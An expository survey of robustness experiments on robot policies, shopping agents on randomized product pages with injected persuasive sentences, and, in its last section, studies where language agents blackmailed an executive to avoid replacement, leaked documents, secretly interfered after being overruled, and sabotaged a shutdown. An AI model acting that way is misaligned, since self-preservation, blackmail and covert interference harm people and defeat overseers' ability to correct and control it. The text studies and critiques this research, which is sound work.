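Much recent work builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks in four groups. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on altered versions of these tasks, with 2,000 versions for each of seven features. The table gives the success rates of four policies, two of which differ mainly in whether they have a camera on the robot's wrist.

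| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
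| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

Across all ten policies, changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced performance the most, but the ranking of changes differs between policies. Sensor noise lowered UniVLA's performance by 70 points and starting pose lowered it by 45, while the same changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 20 and 60.

"Object layout" combines two changes. When the researchers separated them, adding unfamiliar objects barely affected five of the policies, while moving the target object lowered their success considerably. A robot owner who saw only the combined figure would not know that, with these policies, keeping the target in its usual place helps more than clearing the table.

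The "camera viewpoint" change moves only the external camera, so the wrist camera's view stays the same. This probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with a wrist camera and 79 without one. *RoboLab* (2026) moved both cameras at random and compared their positions in successful runs. Runs usually succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its normal pose, while the external camera could move much farther.

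The published version of the benchmark keeps 10,030 altered tasks, after Fei and colleagues removed those that most policies solved. An evaluation runs each task once, according to *DIVA* (2026). Scores have since risen. Every 2025 policy failed about half the time or more when the starting pose changed, but the policy introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 96.2% of such tasks and on 87.8% of the altered tasks overall. Changes of viewpoint remain a weakness. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which covers 33 adjustable attributes, the starting pose still had a marked effect on both policies tested. A ranking of features therefore applies to particular policies and can go out of date within a year.

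In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies through 22 kinds of change at three strengths, totaling 93,800 episodes. They paired each altered episode with an unaltered one that had the same task and seed, and compared policies by the share of normal success each one kept. Covering part of the image did the most damage, leaving 33% on average, followed by errors in the reported position of the robot's hand, which left 39%. Extra objects did the least damage, leaving 78%.

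Some averages hide large differences between policies. Under motion blur, policies kept 46% of their success on average, but individual policies kept between 2% and 69%. One policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths of blur, so tripling the blur's width did no further harm. The policy may be sensitive to any blur, or something else may differ between the altered and unaltered runs. Running the blurring code with its strength set to zero would help to separate these explanations.

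Comparing different kinds of change also requires measuring their strength on a common scale. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) proposes measuring camera and lighting changes against fixed physical ranges, and changes in the robot's pose against the spacing of LIBERO's usual starting positions. This makes the strength of each change explicit, but it doesn't make strengths equivalent across kinds of change.

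### A change that does not reach the policy

Changing a feature of the room may barely change the policy's input. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a test of four policies on a real arm after the room light fell to less than a tenth of its original level. Success changed by −2.5 points (95% confidence interval −23 to +19). Images from the front camera lost only 3% of their brightness, and those from the wrist camera lost 19%, probably because automatic exposure made up for most of the missing light.

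This is a valid test of whether dimming this room affects this robot, though the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial effect. It provides little evidence about whether the policies can cope with dark images, because a robot with the same policy and a fixed exposure might fail in the same room. To learn what the policy responds to, researchers need to lock the exposure and compare the images directly.

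### Altering or removing the instruction

A policy can keep working after someone rewords its instruction either because it links both wordings to the same task or because its actions don't depend on the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on LIBERO's object group, where the robot puts a particular item in a basket, but considerably less often on the group of long tasks.

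They then named a different object in the instruction and counted a run as successful only if the robot moved that object. The success rate fell almost to zero. In one run, the instruction was to pick up the butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, which had been the target in that scene during training. Like the error of the T-maze agent that followed the floor, this one shows what controlled the behavior. The robot could still pick up objects, but it chose which one based on the scene rather than the instruction.

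A policy can ignore the instruction and still succeed if the scene already identifies the task. The tasks in LIBERO's goal group share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99.0% of the object tasks but only 53.2% of the goal tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two newer policies, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7. Replacing the nouns in their instructions had a limited effect on three of the groups and a larger effect on the goal group.

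Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, compared π₀.₅ with ACT, a much smaller model that they trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations. They used 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 episodes for each combination. Four of the changes affected the instruction, and none of them made much difference to ACT, which the researchers suspect ignores it. On tasks for two arms, π₀.₅ lost these shares of its normal success:

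| Instruction | Share of success lost |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| Instruction for another task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

The researchers interpret this as a steady decline as the instruction becomes less like those in training. Paraphrasing the instruction hurt performance almost as much as removing it, which fits a policy that depends on particular wordings. The third row is ambiguous because a robot that obeyed an instruction for another task would also fail the original one, so a low score could mean either obedience or confusion. Recording what the robot did instead would distinguish the two.

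An unfamiliar instruction can apparently disrupt even a policy that makes little use of the information in a familiar one. When Chen and colleagues added a single irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% of its normal success and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while the other five policies kept roughly 60–73%. Rewording tests alone therefore can't establish that a policy is insensitive to language in general.

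### Whether two changes compound

Xie and colleagues also changed features in pairs. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 50.0% with a new texture and new distracting objects, and 55.6% with a new texture and a new background. In the simulator, they tested all 21 pairs of seven features and compared each pair with the more harmful of its two changes:

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

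P_A and P_B are the success rates after each change alone, and P_AB is the success rate after both changes. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%. They concluded that the effects of most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study features separately.

By this standard, two changes don't compound if the milder one makes no further difference once the harsher one is present. But that is an interaction, since the milder change matters only when the harsher one is absent. On the real robot, distracting objects alone lowered success by 11 points. If they had lowered it by the same amount when the texture also changed, success with both changes would have been 41.7% instead of 50.0%. With 36 trials, that is a difference of three successes, too few to tell the two possibilities apart.

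Fei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion using a different standard. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each. Their measure is a covariance, and its sign depends on a simple comparison:

P_AB × P_0 versus P_A × P_B

P_0 is the success rate with nothing changed. If the left side is smaller, the pair does more damage than it would if each change removed the same proportion of successes whether or not the other was present. For camera viewpoint and lighting, with P_0 taken as 97.1%, the possible standards give these predictions:

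| Assumption | Predicted success with both changes |
|---|---|
| Only the more harmful change matters | 57.3% |
| Each change removes a fixed proportion | 48.4% |
| Each change removes a fixed number of points | 42.3% |
| Measured | 39.7% |

The drop from changing both features is much larger than it would be if each change cut the success rate by a fixed proportion, but close to the sum of the two separate drops. All 15 pairs did worse than fixed proportions would predict, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. Only 7 did worse than the sum of the separate drops would predict. For camera viewpoint and starting pose, that sum implies a success rate slightly below zero, so the actual rate had to be higher than predicted.

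The choice of standard does not fully explain the disagreement. In Fei and colleagues' data, every pair of changes scored at least 18% below the more harmful change alone, far outside the range that Xie and colleagues found for most pairs. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues' simulated policies were trained in environments where every feature varied, while OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO's standard scenes.

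### Dividing a drop among its causes

When changes compound, the share that each one receives depends on the order in which someone counts them. Suppose a robot has these invented success rates:

| | Old lighting | New lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera position | 90% | 80% |
| New camera position | 50% | 20% |

The total drop is 70 points. If we change the camera first, success falls from 90% to 50%, so the camera is assigned 40 points and the lighting the remaining 30. If we change the lighting first, the lighting is assigned 10 points and the camera 60. Both calculations are correct, and neither order is more natural, because both features changed together when the robot moved.

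The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over the orders. The camera receives (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 points and the lighting (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, which add up to 70. For k features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the drop when only the features in S have changed. The last bracket is the extra drop from also changing i, and the fraction before it is the proportion of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

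An exact calculation for k features needs the success rate for all 2ᵏ combinations of old and new values. Seven features have 128 combinations, which would take 25,600 episodes at 200 each. That is feasible in a simulator but not on most real robots. The 22 changes in Chen and colleagues' benchmark would have more than four million combinations. Researchers can instead estimate the shares from a sample of the orders.

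A feature's share of the drop in success also depends on what else changed. In Fei and colleagues' results for pairs of changes, moving the camera accounts for 41 points when the lighting also changed, but only 30 when the robot's starting pose also changed. The new starting pose already caused many failures, so fewer successes were left for the camera move to turn into failures.

Someone deciding what to repair starts with every feature already changed, so the order is no longer arbitrary. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) defines a cause's contribution as how much the risk of failure would fall if that cause alone were removed. In the invented example, restoring the camera recovers 60 points and restoring the lighting recovers 30. These figures don't need to add up to 70, because each is the benefit of a separate repair. The method estimates this benefit from the policy's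 inputs without rerunning the robot.

### Attribution from recorded data

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used Shapley values to explain why a predictive model performs worse on new data. They divide the drop among mechanisms, meaning the rules by which each variable depends on its direct causes. The probability of a complete record is the product of these mechanisms:

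P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

To find the effect of changing some of the mechanisms, the method combines those mechanisms from the new setting with the rest from the old one. It doesn't require collecting data for each combination, because it gives more weight to old records that would be more common under that combination. The weights come from classifiers trained to distinguish old records from new ones.

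In one test, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States with many of the older patients removed. When they tested it on hospitals in the South, its error, measured by the Brier score, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. Retraining with older patients added to the data reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age, although the two percentages needn't match because retraining also changes the model.

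The method depends on three assumptions:

- The researchers know which variables directly cause which others, and have measured all of them.
- Each mechanism can change while the others stay the same.
- Anything that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one.

Zhang and colleagues use a model that predicts Y from X to show why causal structure matters. In one case, X causes Y and the distribution of X shifts, while in the other, Y causes X and the distribution of Y shifts. The model's error can rise by the same amount in both cases, even though different mechanisms are responsible. Observational data generally can't distinguish the two cases.

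The dimmed room illustrates the second assumption. The light level and the exposure time may both have changed, but the rule the camera uses to set exposure did not. Treating the two changes as independent would split the credit for the behavioral shift between a cause and its effect. With the correct causal structure, all the credit goes to the change in light. If someone had also locked the exposure, the camera's rule would have changed too and could get some of the credit.

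The third assumption fails for a robot whose camera never moved during training, because no old record contains the new viewpoint and reweighting the records cannot add it. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. A second problem is that an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so records from the same episode are not independent samples. In a simulator, an experimenter can avoid both problems by building the combinations of features and running the policy in them.

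### What an average over orders can hide

Very different behavior can produce identical Shapley values. Compare the robot in the example above with another invented robot whose losses simply add up:

| | Robot with an interaction | Robot without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 90% | 90% |
| Only the camera moved | 50% | 40% |
| Only the lighting changed | 80% | 70% |
| Both changed | 20% | 20% |
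| Shapley value of the camera | 50 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value of the lighting | 20 points | 20 points |

Restoring the lighting in the new room recovers 30 points for one robot and 20 for the other. An owner who saw only the Shapley values would expect 20 in both cases. Opposite effects can also cancel. If a lighting change lowered performance by 10 points with the old camera position and raised it by 10 with the new one, its Shapley value would be zero, even though it affects performance in both positions.

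Shapley values remain useful as a summary, since they always add up to the total drop and assign nothing to a feature that never makes a difference. The remedy is to report the interaction separately. For the robot with an interaction, changing the camera alone lowers performance by 40 points, changing the lighting alone lowers it by 10, and changing both lowers it by 20 more than the sum of those two drops. Shapley values split those 20 points equally between the two features. With seven features, measuring each change alone and every pair takes 29 combinations, including the unchanged setting, instead of 128, but leaves any interaction among three or more features unmeasured.

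## Shopping agents on randomized web pages

A web page is much easier to rearrange than a robot's workplace. Each time a page loads, a program can randomize every product's price, rating, label and position independently of one another. Economists already have methods for inferring from people's choices how much weight they give each product feature. A language agent that shops for a user chooses from the same kind of page, so researchers can study it in much the same way.

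### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products from one category in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

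For each category, a program generated 500 pages. On every page, it made these changes:

- It shuffled the positions of the eight products.
- It multiplied each price by a random factor, which fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time.
- It moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars.
- It multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor.
- It put a "Sponsored" label on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" label on one of the others, and an "Only X Remaining" label on another.

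Because the features are drawn independently, products in the top row have, on average, the same prices and ratings as products in the bottom row. The researchers can compare the rows across all 4,000 pages, then use the same pages to compare high and low prices, and likewise for the other features. Unlike the distances in a maze, a product's price and rating don't constrain each other, so collinearity isn't a problem.

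The labels are an exception. No product ever has two of them, so the experiment can't measure how they interact.

### From a coefficient to a purchase

To estimate the effects, Allouah and colleagues used conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden described in 1974:

P(i) = exp(β·x_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j)

Here x_i lists the features of product i, β lists their weights, and β·x_i is the product's score. The formula turns the eight scores on a page into probabilities that add up to 1. Each product also gets its own constant, which accounts for everything about it that never changes, such as its brand and picture.

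For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label has a weight of 1.060. Adding the label multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.060, or about 2.89. If the agent would otherwise buy the product 10% of the time, the odds rise from 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 to 0.321, and the probability becomes 0.321/1.321 = 24.3%. If it would otherwise buy the product half the time, the label raises the probability to 74.3%.

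The table applies this calculation to several changes, always for a product that starts at 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rightmost column to leftmost | 7.6% | 25.4% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating up by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
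| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price up by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The models agree on the direction of every effect except that of a product's column. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would buy that one 11% of the time and the one to its right 27% of the time. The best position for a seller's product therefore depends on which model is shopping.

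The position effects don't depend on how the models read screenshots. When the researchers supplied the products as a plain list of data, without a page or pictures, the order still affected the agents' choices. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't significantly change the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row.

### Sponsored labels and sponsored positions

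The negative effect of the "Sponsored" label applies only when position stays the same. In a real shop, sellers usually buy the label and a better position together. For GPT-4.1, the label alone lowers a 10% chance of purchase to 8.0%, but the label combined with a move from the bottom row to the top raises it to 19.8%.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests the label and position together. In its simulated shop, sponsored products occupy labeled positions near the top of the search results. Moving a worse product into one of these positions raised its purchases from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60. With sponsored placement turned on, GPT-5.6-Sol-low bought the best product 63.3% of the time, down from 100%. The randomized pages suggest that these shifts came from the position rather than a preference for advertisements, and that the label slightly discouraged purchases, although the two studies used different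 shops and models.

### Pairs of products in an intercepted shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, put a program between the agent and an existing test shop to edit each page before the agent reads it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs, can click and scroll, and finishes when it puts one product in the cart or has taken ten actions.

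In a third of the trials, the program left both pages unchanged. In the others, it added a sentence below the title of the first or second product, such as "This product is a best seller!" Ten sentences, 50 pairs of products and three conditions make 1,500 trials. The researchers tested 17 models and, with further variations, ran more than 80,000 trials. They also had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

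The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

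GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of anything else, so its apparent resistance to persuasion is weak evidence of how it would respond to the added sentences if order mattered less.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to these features than people are. But the estimate for each agent describes one chooser, while the estimate for humans averages over 30 people. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though price determined every choice. The people also used a separate interface instead of browsing the shop.

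The program randomized the sentences, but the ratings and prices in the table came from the shop's catalog, so a cheaper product might also have differed in some other way that attracted the agents. To test this, the researchers selected pairs with equal ratings and set their prices equal. After this change, none of the 17 models had a statistically significant preference for the originally cheaper product. The agents had therefore been responding to the displayed price rather than to other differences between the products.

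### How the rest of the page changes an effect

Setting the prices equal also increased the effect of the added sentences. For GPT-5, the effect rose from 21.7 to 53.3 percentage points on the same pairs of products. Some of this increase may be arithmetic, because a feature with the same weight in the formula can add fewer percentage points when another feature already makes one choice very likely. For example, a sentence that multiplies the odds by 2.72 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

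A weight estimated on one set of pages may be badly wrong for another, however. Allouah and colleagues also tested pages on which all eight listings were identical except that one cost 10% less. The weights from their main experiment predict that an agent would buy the cheaper one about 15% of the time, but all three models bought it at least 98% of the time. Price evidently has far more influence when nothing else distinguishes the products.

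Purchase rates can also be so high that they barely distinguish one cue from another. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a one-sentence cue to one of them. GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six different cues.

The researchers then raised the price of that product until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the required increase the price equivalent:

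price equivalent = the smallest price increase g at which P(choose the product with the addition) ≤ ½

For the six additions, it ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The ranking could also reverse. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time and one with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" 72% of the time. But the stock message was worth a price increase of 1.6%, and the buyer message was worth 22.3%.

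A large price equivalent can mean either that a sentence has a strong effect or that price has a weak one. Nova Micro, one of the seven models in the main comparison, kept choosing a product with a strong sales claim even when it cost more than twice as much. But without any added sentence, it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%.

Allouah and colleagues also calculated price equivalents, but from the weights in their formula. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label offsets a 92% price increase, since exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92. This assumes the formula stays accurate at prices that rarely appeared. Their program at least doubled a product's price only about 1% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this assumption by testing price increases directly, up to 26% in most of their 113,472 trials.

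They also tested whether persuasive sentences interact. A product could have any combination of a sales claim, an expert recommendation and a scarcity warning, with neutral sentences of similar length replacing any that were left out. They found no significant interactions for GPT-4o, but they used only six pairs of products, so they could have missed moderate ones.

### When the model changes

Updating a model can change how a page's features affect its choices, even when the page stays the same. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. In experiments that changed only the products' positions, the weight of the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. If all the products were identical, the top row's share of purchases would have risen from 48% to 64%. The most popular product also changed in some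 categories.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In late September 2025, the researchers repeated experiments they had first run in early August. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a stronger preference for the top row.

Newer versions don't always do better. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 57% of the time, Sonnet 3.7 7% and Sonnet 4 29%. In tests like this, the models' explanations sometimes described all the products as identical and sometimes mentioned the better offer but dismissed it as a display error. If these explanations are accurate, the first kind of failure comes from misreading the page and the second from how the model makes its choice.

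### Separating wording from substance

Some of the persuasive sentences that Cherep and colleagues added also give information relevant to the purchase. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter is evidence of quality. These two had the largest effects of the ten. An agent that responds to them may be using that information, so the average effect of the sentences doesn't measure how easily wording alone can sway it.

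Buecheler and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it," which conveys the same fact. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for the product with the positive wording, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference. GPT-4o's choices also depended on whether the experts recommending a product had relevant expertise. "Recommended by audio experts" added only 1.9% to the price it accepted for a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from relevant experts.

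In a simulated negotiation, researchers can remove the partner's wording altogether. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which an agent bargains over a price with a simulated partner. Fixed rules, with some randomness, determine what the partner offers and when it accepts or walks away. The simulator also chooses a tone, such as friendly or pressuring, and a separate language model writes a message to match. The message doesn't affect the partner's offers, so researchers can switch it off without changing the partner's rules.

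An agent's score was the share of the bargaining range it captured, from the lowest price the seller would accept to the highest the buyer would pay. An agent that made no deal scored zero.

| Agent | With messages | Without messages | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.6 (−0.1 to 7.0) |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.8% | 63.0% | 4.2 (0.6 to 7.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 21.6% | 2.8 (−0.8 to 6.6) |

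All three agents did better without the messages, although the difference is statistically significant only for Grok. Claude and Grok made deals about as often as before but got better prices. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 also did better without messages, by 3.6 points. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse, so the direction of the effect is uncertain for that model.

Even informative messages hurt the agents' results. Zhang and colleagues compared partners that follow the same economic rules but differ in whether their tone reveals how tough they are. All 13 agents captured less from the partners with the revealing tone, by 0.9 to 6.3 points. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

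Switching off the messages doesn't change the partner's rules, but it can change the partner's offers, because the partner reacts to the agent. An agent that concedes less in the first round may face different prices in the second. The differences in the table include these indirect effects as well as the agent's immediate response to the text.

### What the experiments leave out

A randomized experiment can't estimate the effect of a feature it doesn't vary. In the main experiment by Allouah and colleagues, titles and pictures never changed, so each product's constant included their effects. In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category using only facts about the product. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised the product's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points. A new title changes wording, order and emphasis together,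 so separating their effects would take further experiments. Cherep and colleagues later found in *Visual Persuasion* (2026) that realistic edits to product images also change what models choose.

The tasks are also short. One study shows the agent a single screenshot, and the other opens both product pages in advance. In an ordinary shop, the agent has to search and decide which products to look at, so a feature can affect a purchase by keeping the agent from opening a page. In one *CAVEAT* case, the search results show the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needs appears only on the product's page. An agent that compares only the search results may reject the product that would have cost the least.

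Real users also tend to say what they want. When Allouah and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore position and prioritize price, the weight of price went from −1.586 to −9.243, and the "Overall Pick" label lost much of its influence. Effects measured with a generic request may therefore poorly predict what an agent will do for someone on a budget.

More realistic products can change the results too. Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with ones based on Amazon's price history and told the agents what they were bargaining over. The harm from a revealing tone then shrank for all 11 models they retested. They suggest that a known market price gives an agent a more reliable guide than the partner's tone.

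## Language agents in blackmail and shutdown scenarios

Changing one feature of a written story is harder than changing one feature of a shopping page, where a program can raise a price by 10% and leave the rest alone. A threat or a motive takes several sentences to describe, and those sentences can also change what kind of story the model seems to be in. This problem is central to two disputes that began in 2025, one about models that blackmailed an executive and the other about models that sabotaged a shutdown. In both, the two sides mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about which part of the scenario caused it.

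### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes experiments in which 16 models handled email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails reveal that the company's new leaders have different priorities and plan to replace the model. They also reveal that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

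The experiments varied two features separately: the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. In the condition with a threat but no conflict, the model was told that its replacement would share its goal. The condition with a conflict but no threat used a second scenario, in which the model could leak confidential documents to an outsider who shared its goal.

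| Threat of replacement | Conflict of goals | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% |
| Yes | No | Models still blackmailed |
| No | Yes | Every model leaked documents at least some of the time |
| No | No | No blackmail, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked documents, at a low rate |

In these scenarios, a threat alone was enough to produce blackmail, and a conflict alone was enough to produce leaks. The results don't show which feature has the stronger effect, because the two tests measured different acts.

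The way researchers develop such scenarios can also mislead them, a problem that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose researchers write a scenario that includes a threat to the model, see no misbehavior, and revise the text until some appears. If they then delete the threat and misbehavior becomes rarer, the drop is only weak evidence that the model was protecting itself. They chose the wording because it produced misbehavior with the threat in place, so many other edits might have lowered the rate too.

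*Agentic Misalignment* lists the changes its researchers made to draw out the behavior, so the concern applies to its comparisons. Researchers could check this with an edit of similar length that leaves the threat in place, much as recoloring Breakout's score display was a control for recoloring its bricks. If blackmail fell only when the threat was removed, that would be much stronger evidence that the threat caused it.

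### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes, and some unintentionally prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper argues that the blackmail scenario similarly steered models toward the result. It put them under strong pressure and closed off other ways of meeting the goal, as the blackmail report's own supplementary material acknowledges. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

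This objection concerns features the researchers held fixed, such as the lack of alternatives. Removing the threat might have a different effect in a story where the model could appeal to someone who could stop the replacement.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a way to test whether a scenario's alarming plot affects the model's behavior. Many scenarios give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down. An experimenter could keep the conflict but make the subject harmless, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the conflicting instructions explain the behavior, and there is no need to assume that the model wants to survive.

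In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to their blackmail scenario, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of work as a search for possible failures, not an estimate of how common they are. They want concrete examples that developers can measure and guard against before giving agents more authority. Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated a defense based on worst cases. They accept that single examples can reveal a risk, but argue that nobody can judge its size without knowing how reliably the behavior recurs and under what conditions.

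Both positions are reasonable, and they concern different claims. One striking transcript is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but attributing the failure to self-preservation requires comparisons that aren't biased by how the transcript was found.

### How newer models score

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on Anthropic's tests of this kind. However, the paper's training experiments show that very different changes in a policy can lead to a score of zero.

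Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

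A much smaller dataset, less similar to the tests, worked just as well. In it, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

Two released models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests and almost never blackmails in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate partly reflects the tests' similarity to its training, so it is a poor guide to how the model would respond to a threat in another setting.

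Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name, which should be irrelevant to an agent weighing threats and goals. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would, and that the name Claude restores some of the character that safety training gave it.

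Another experiment supports this account. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. This is evidence about how the behavior originated, and it fits Summerfield and colleagues' comparison of a model to an actor, whose behavior on stage is a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. But Sonnet 4's blackmail rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the behavior.

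New scenarios can still produce new failures. Lynch and colleagues put 12 recent models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model had objected to a planned experiment and the team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never secretly interfered in their combined 200 runs, although each openly overrode the team at least twice.

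The researchers warn against using these figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by testing it on only a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that showed no secret interference in this version might have shown it in a different one. The sample is also small, at 20 runs per model, so a model with no cases could still have a true rate as high as 16%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

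### Models that sabotaged a shutdown

The second dispute began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) asked models to solve a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would soon shut down, leaving the series unfinished.

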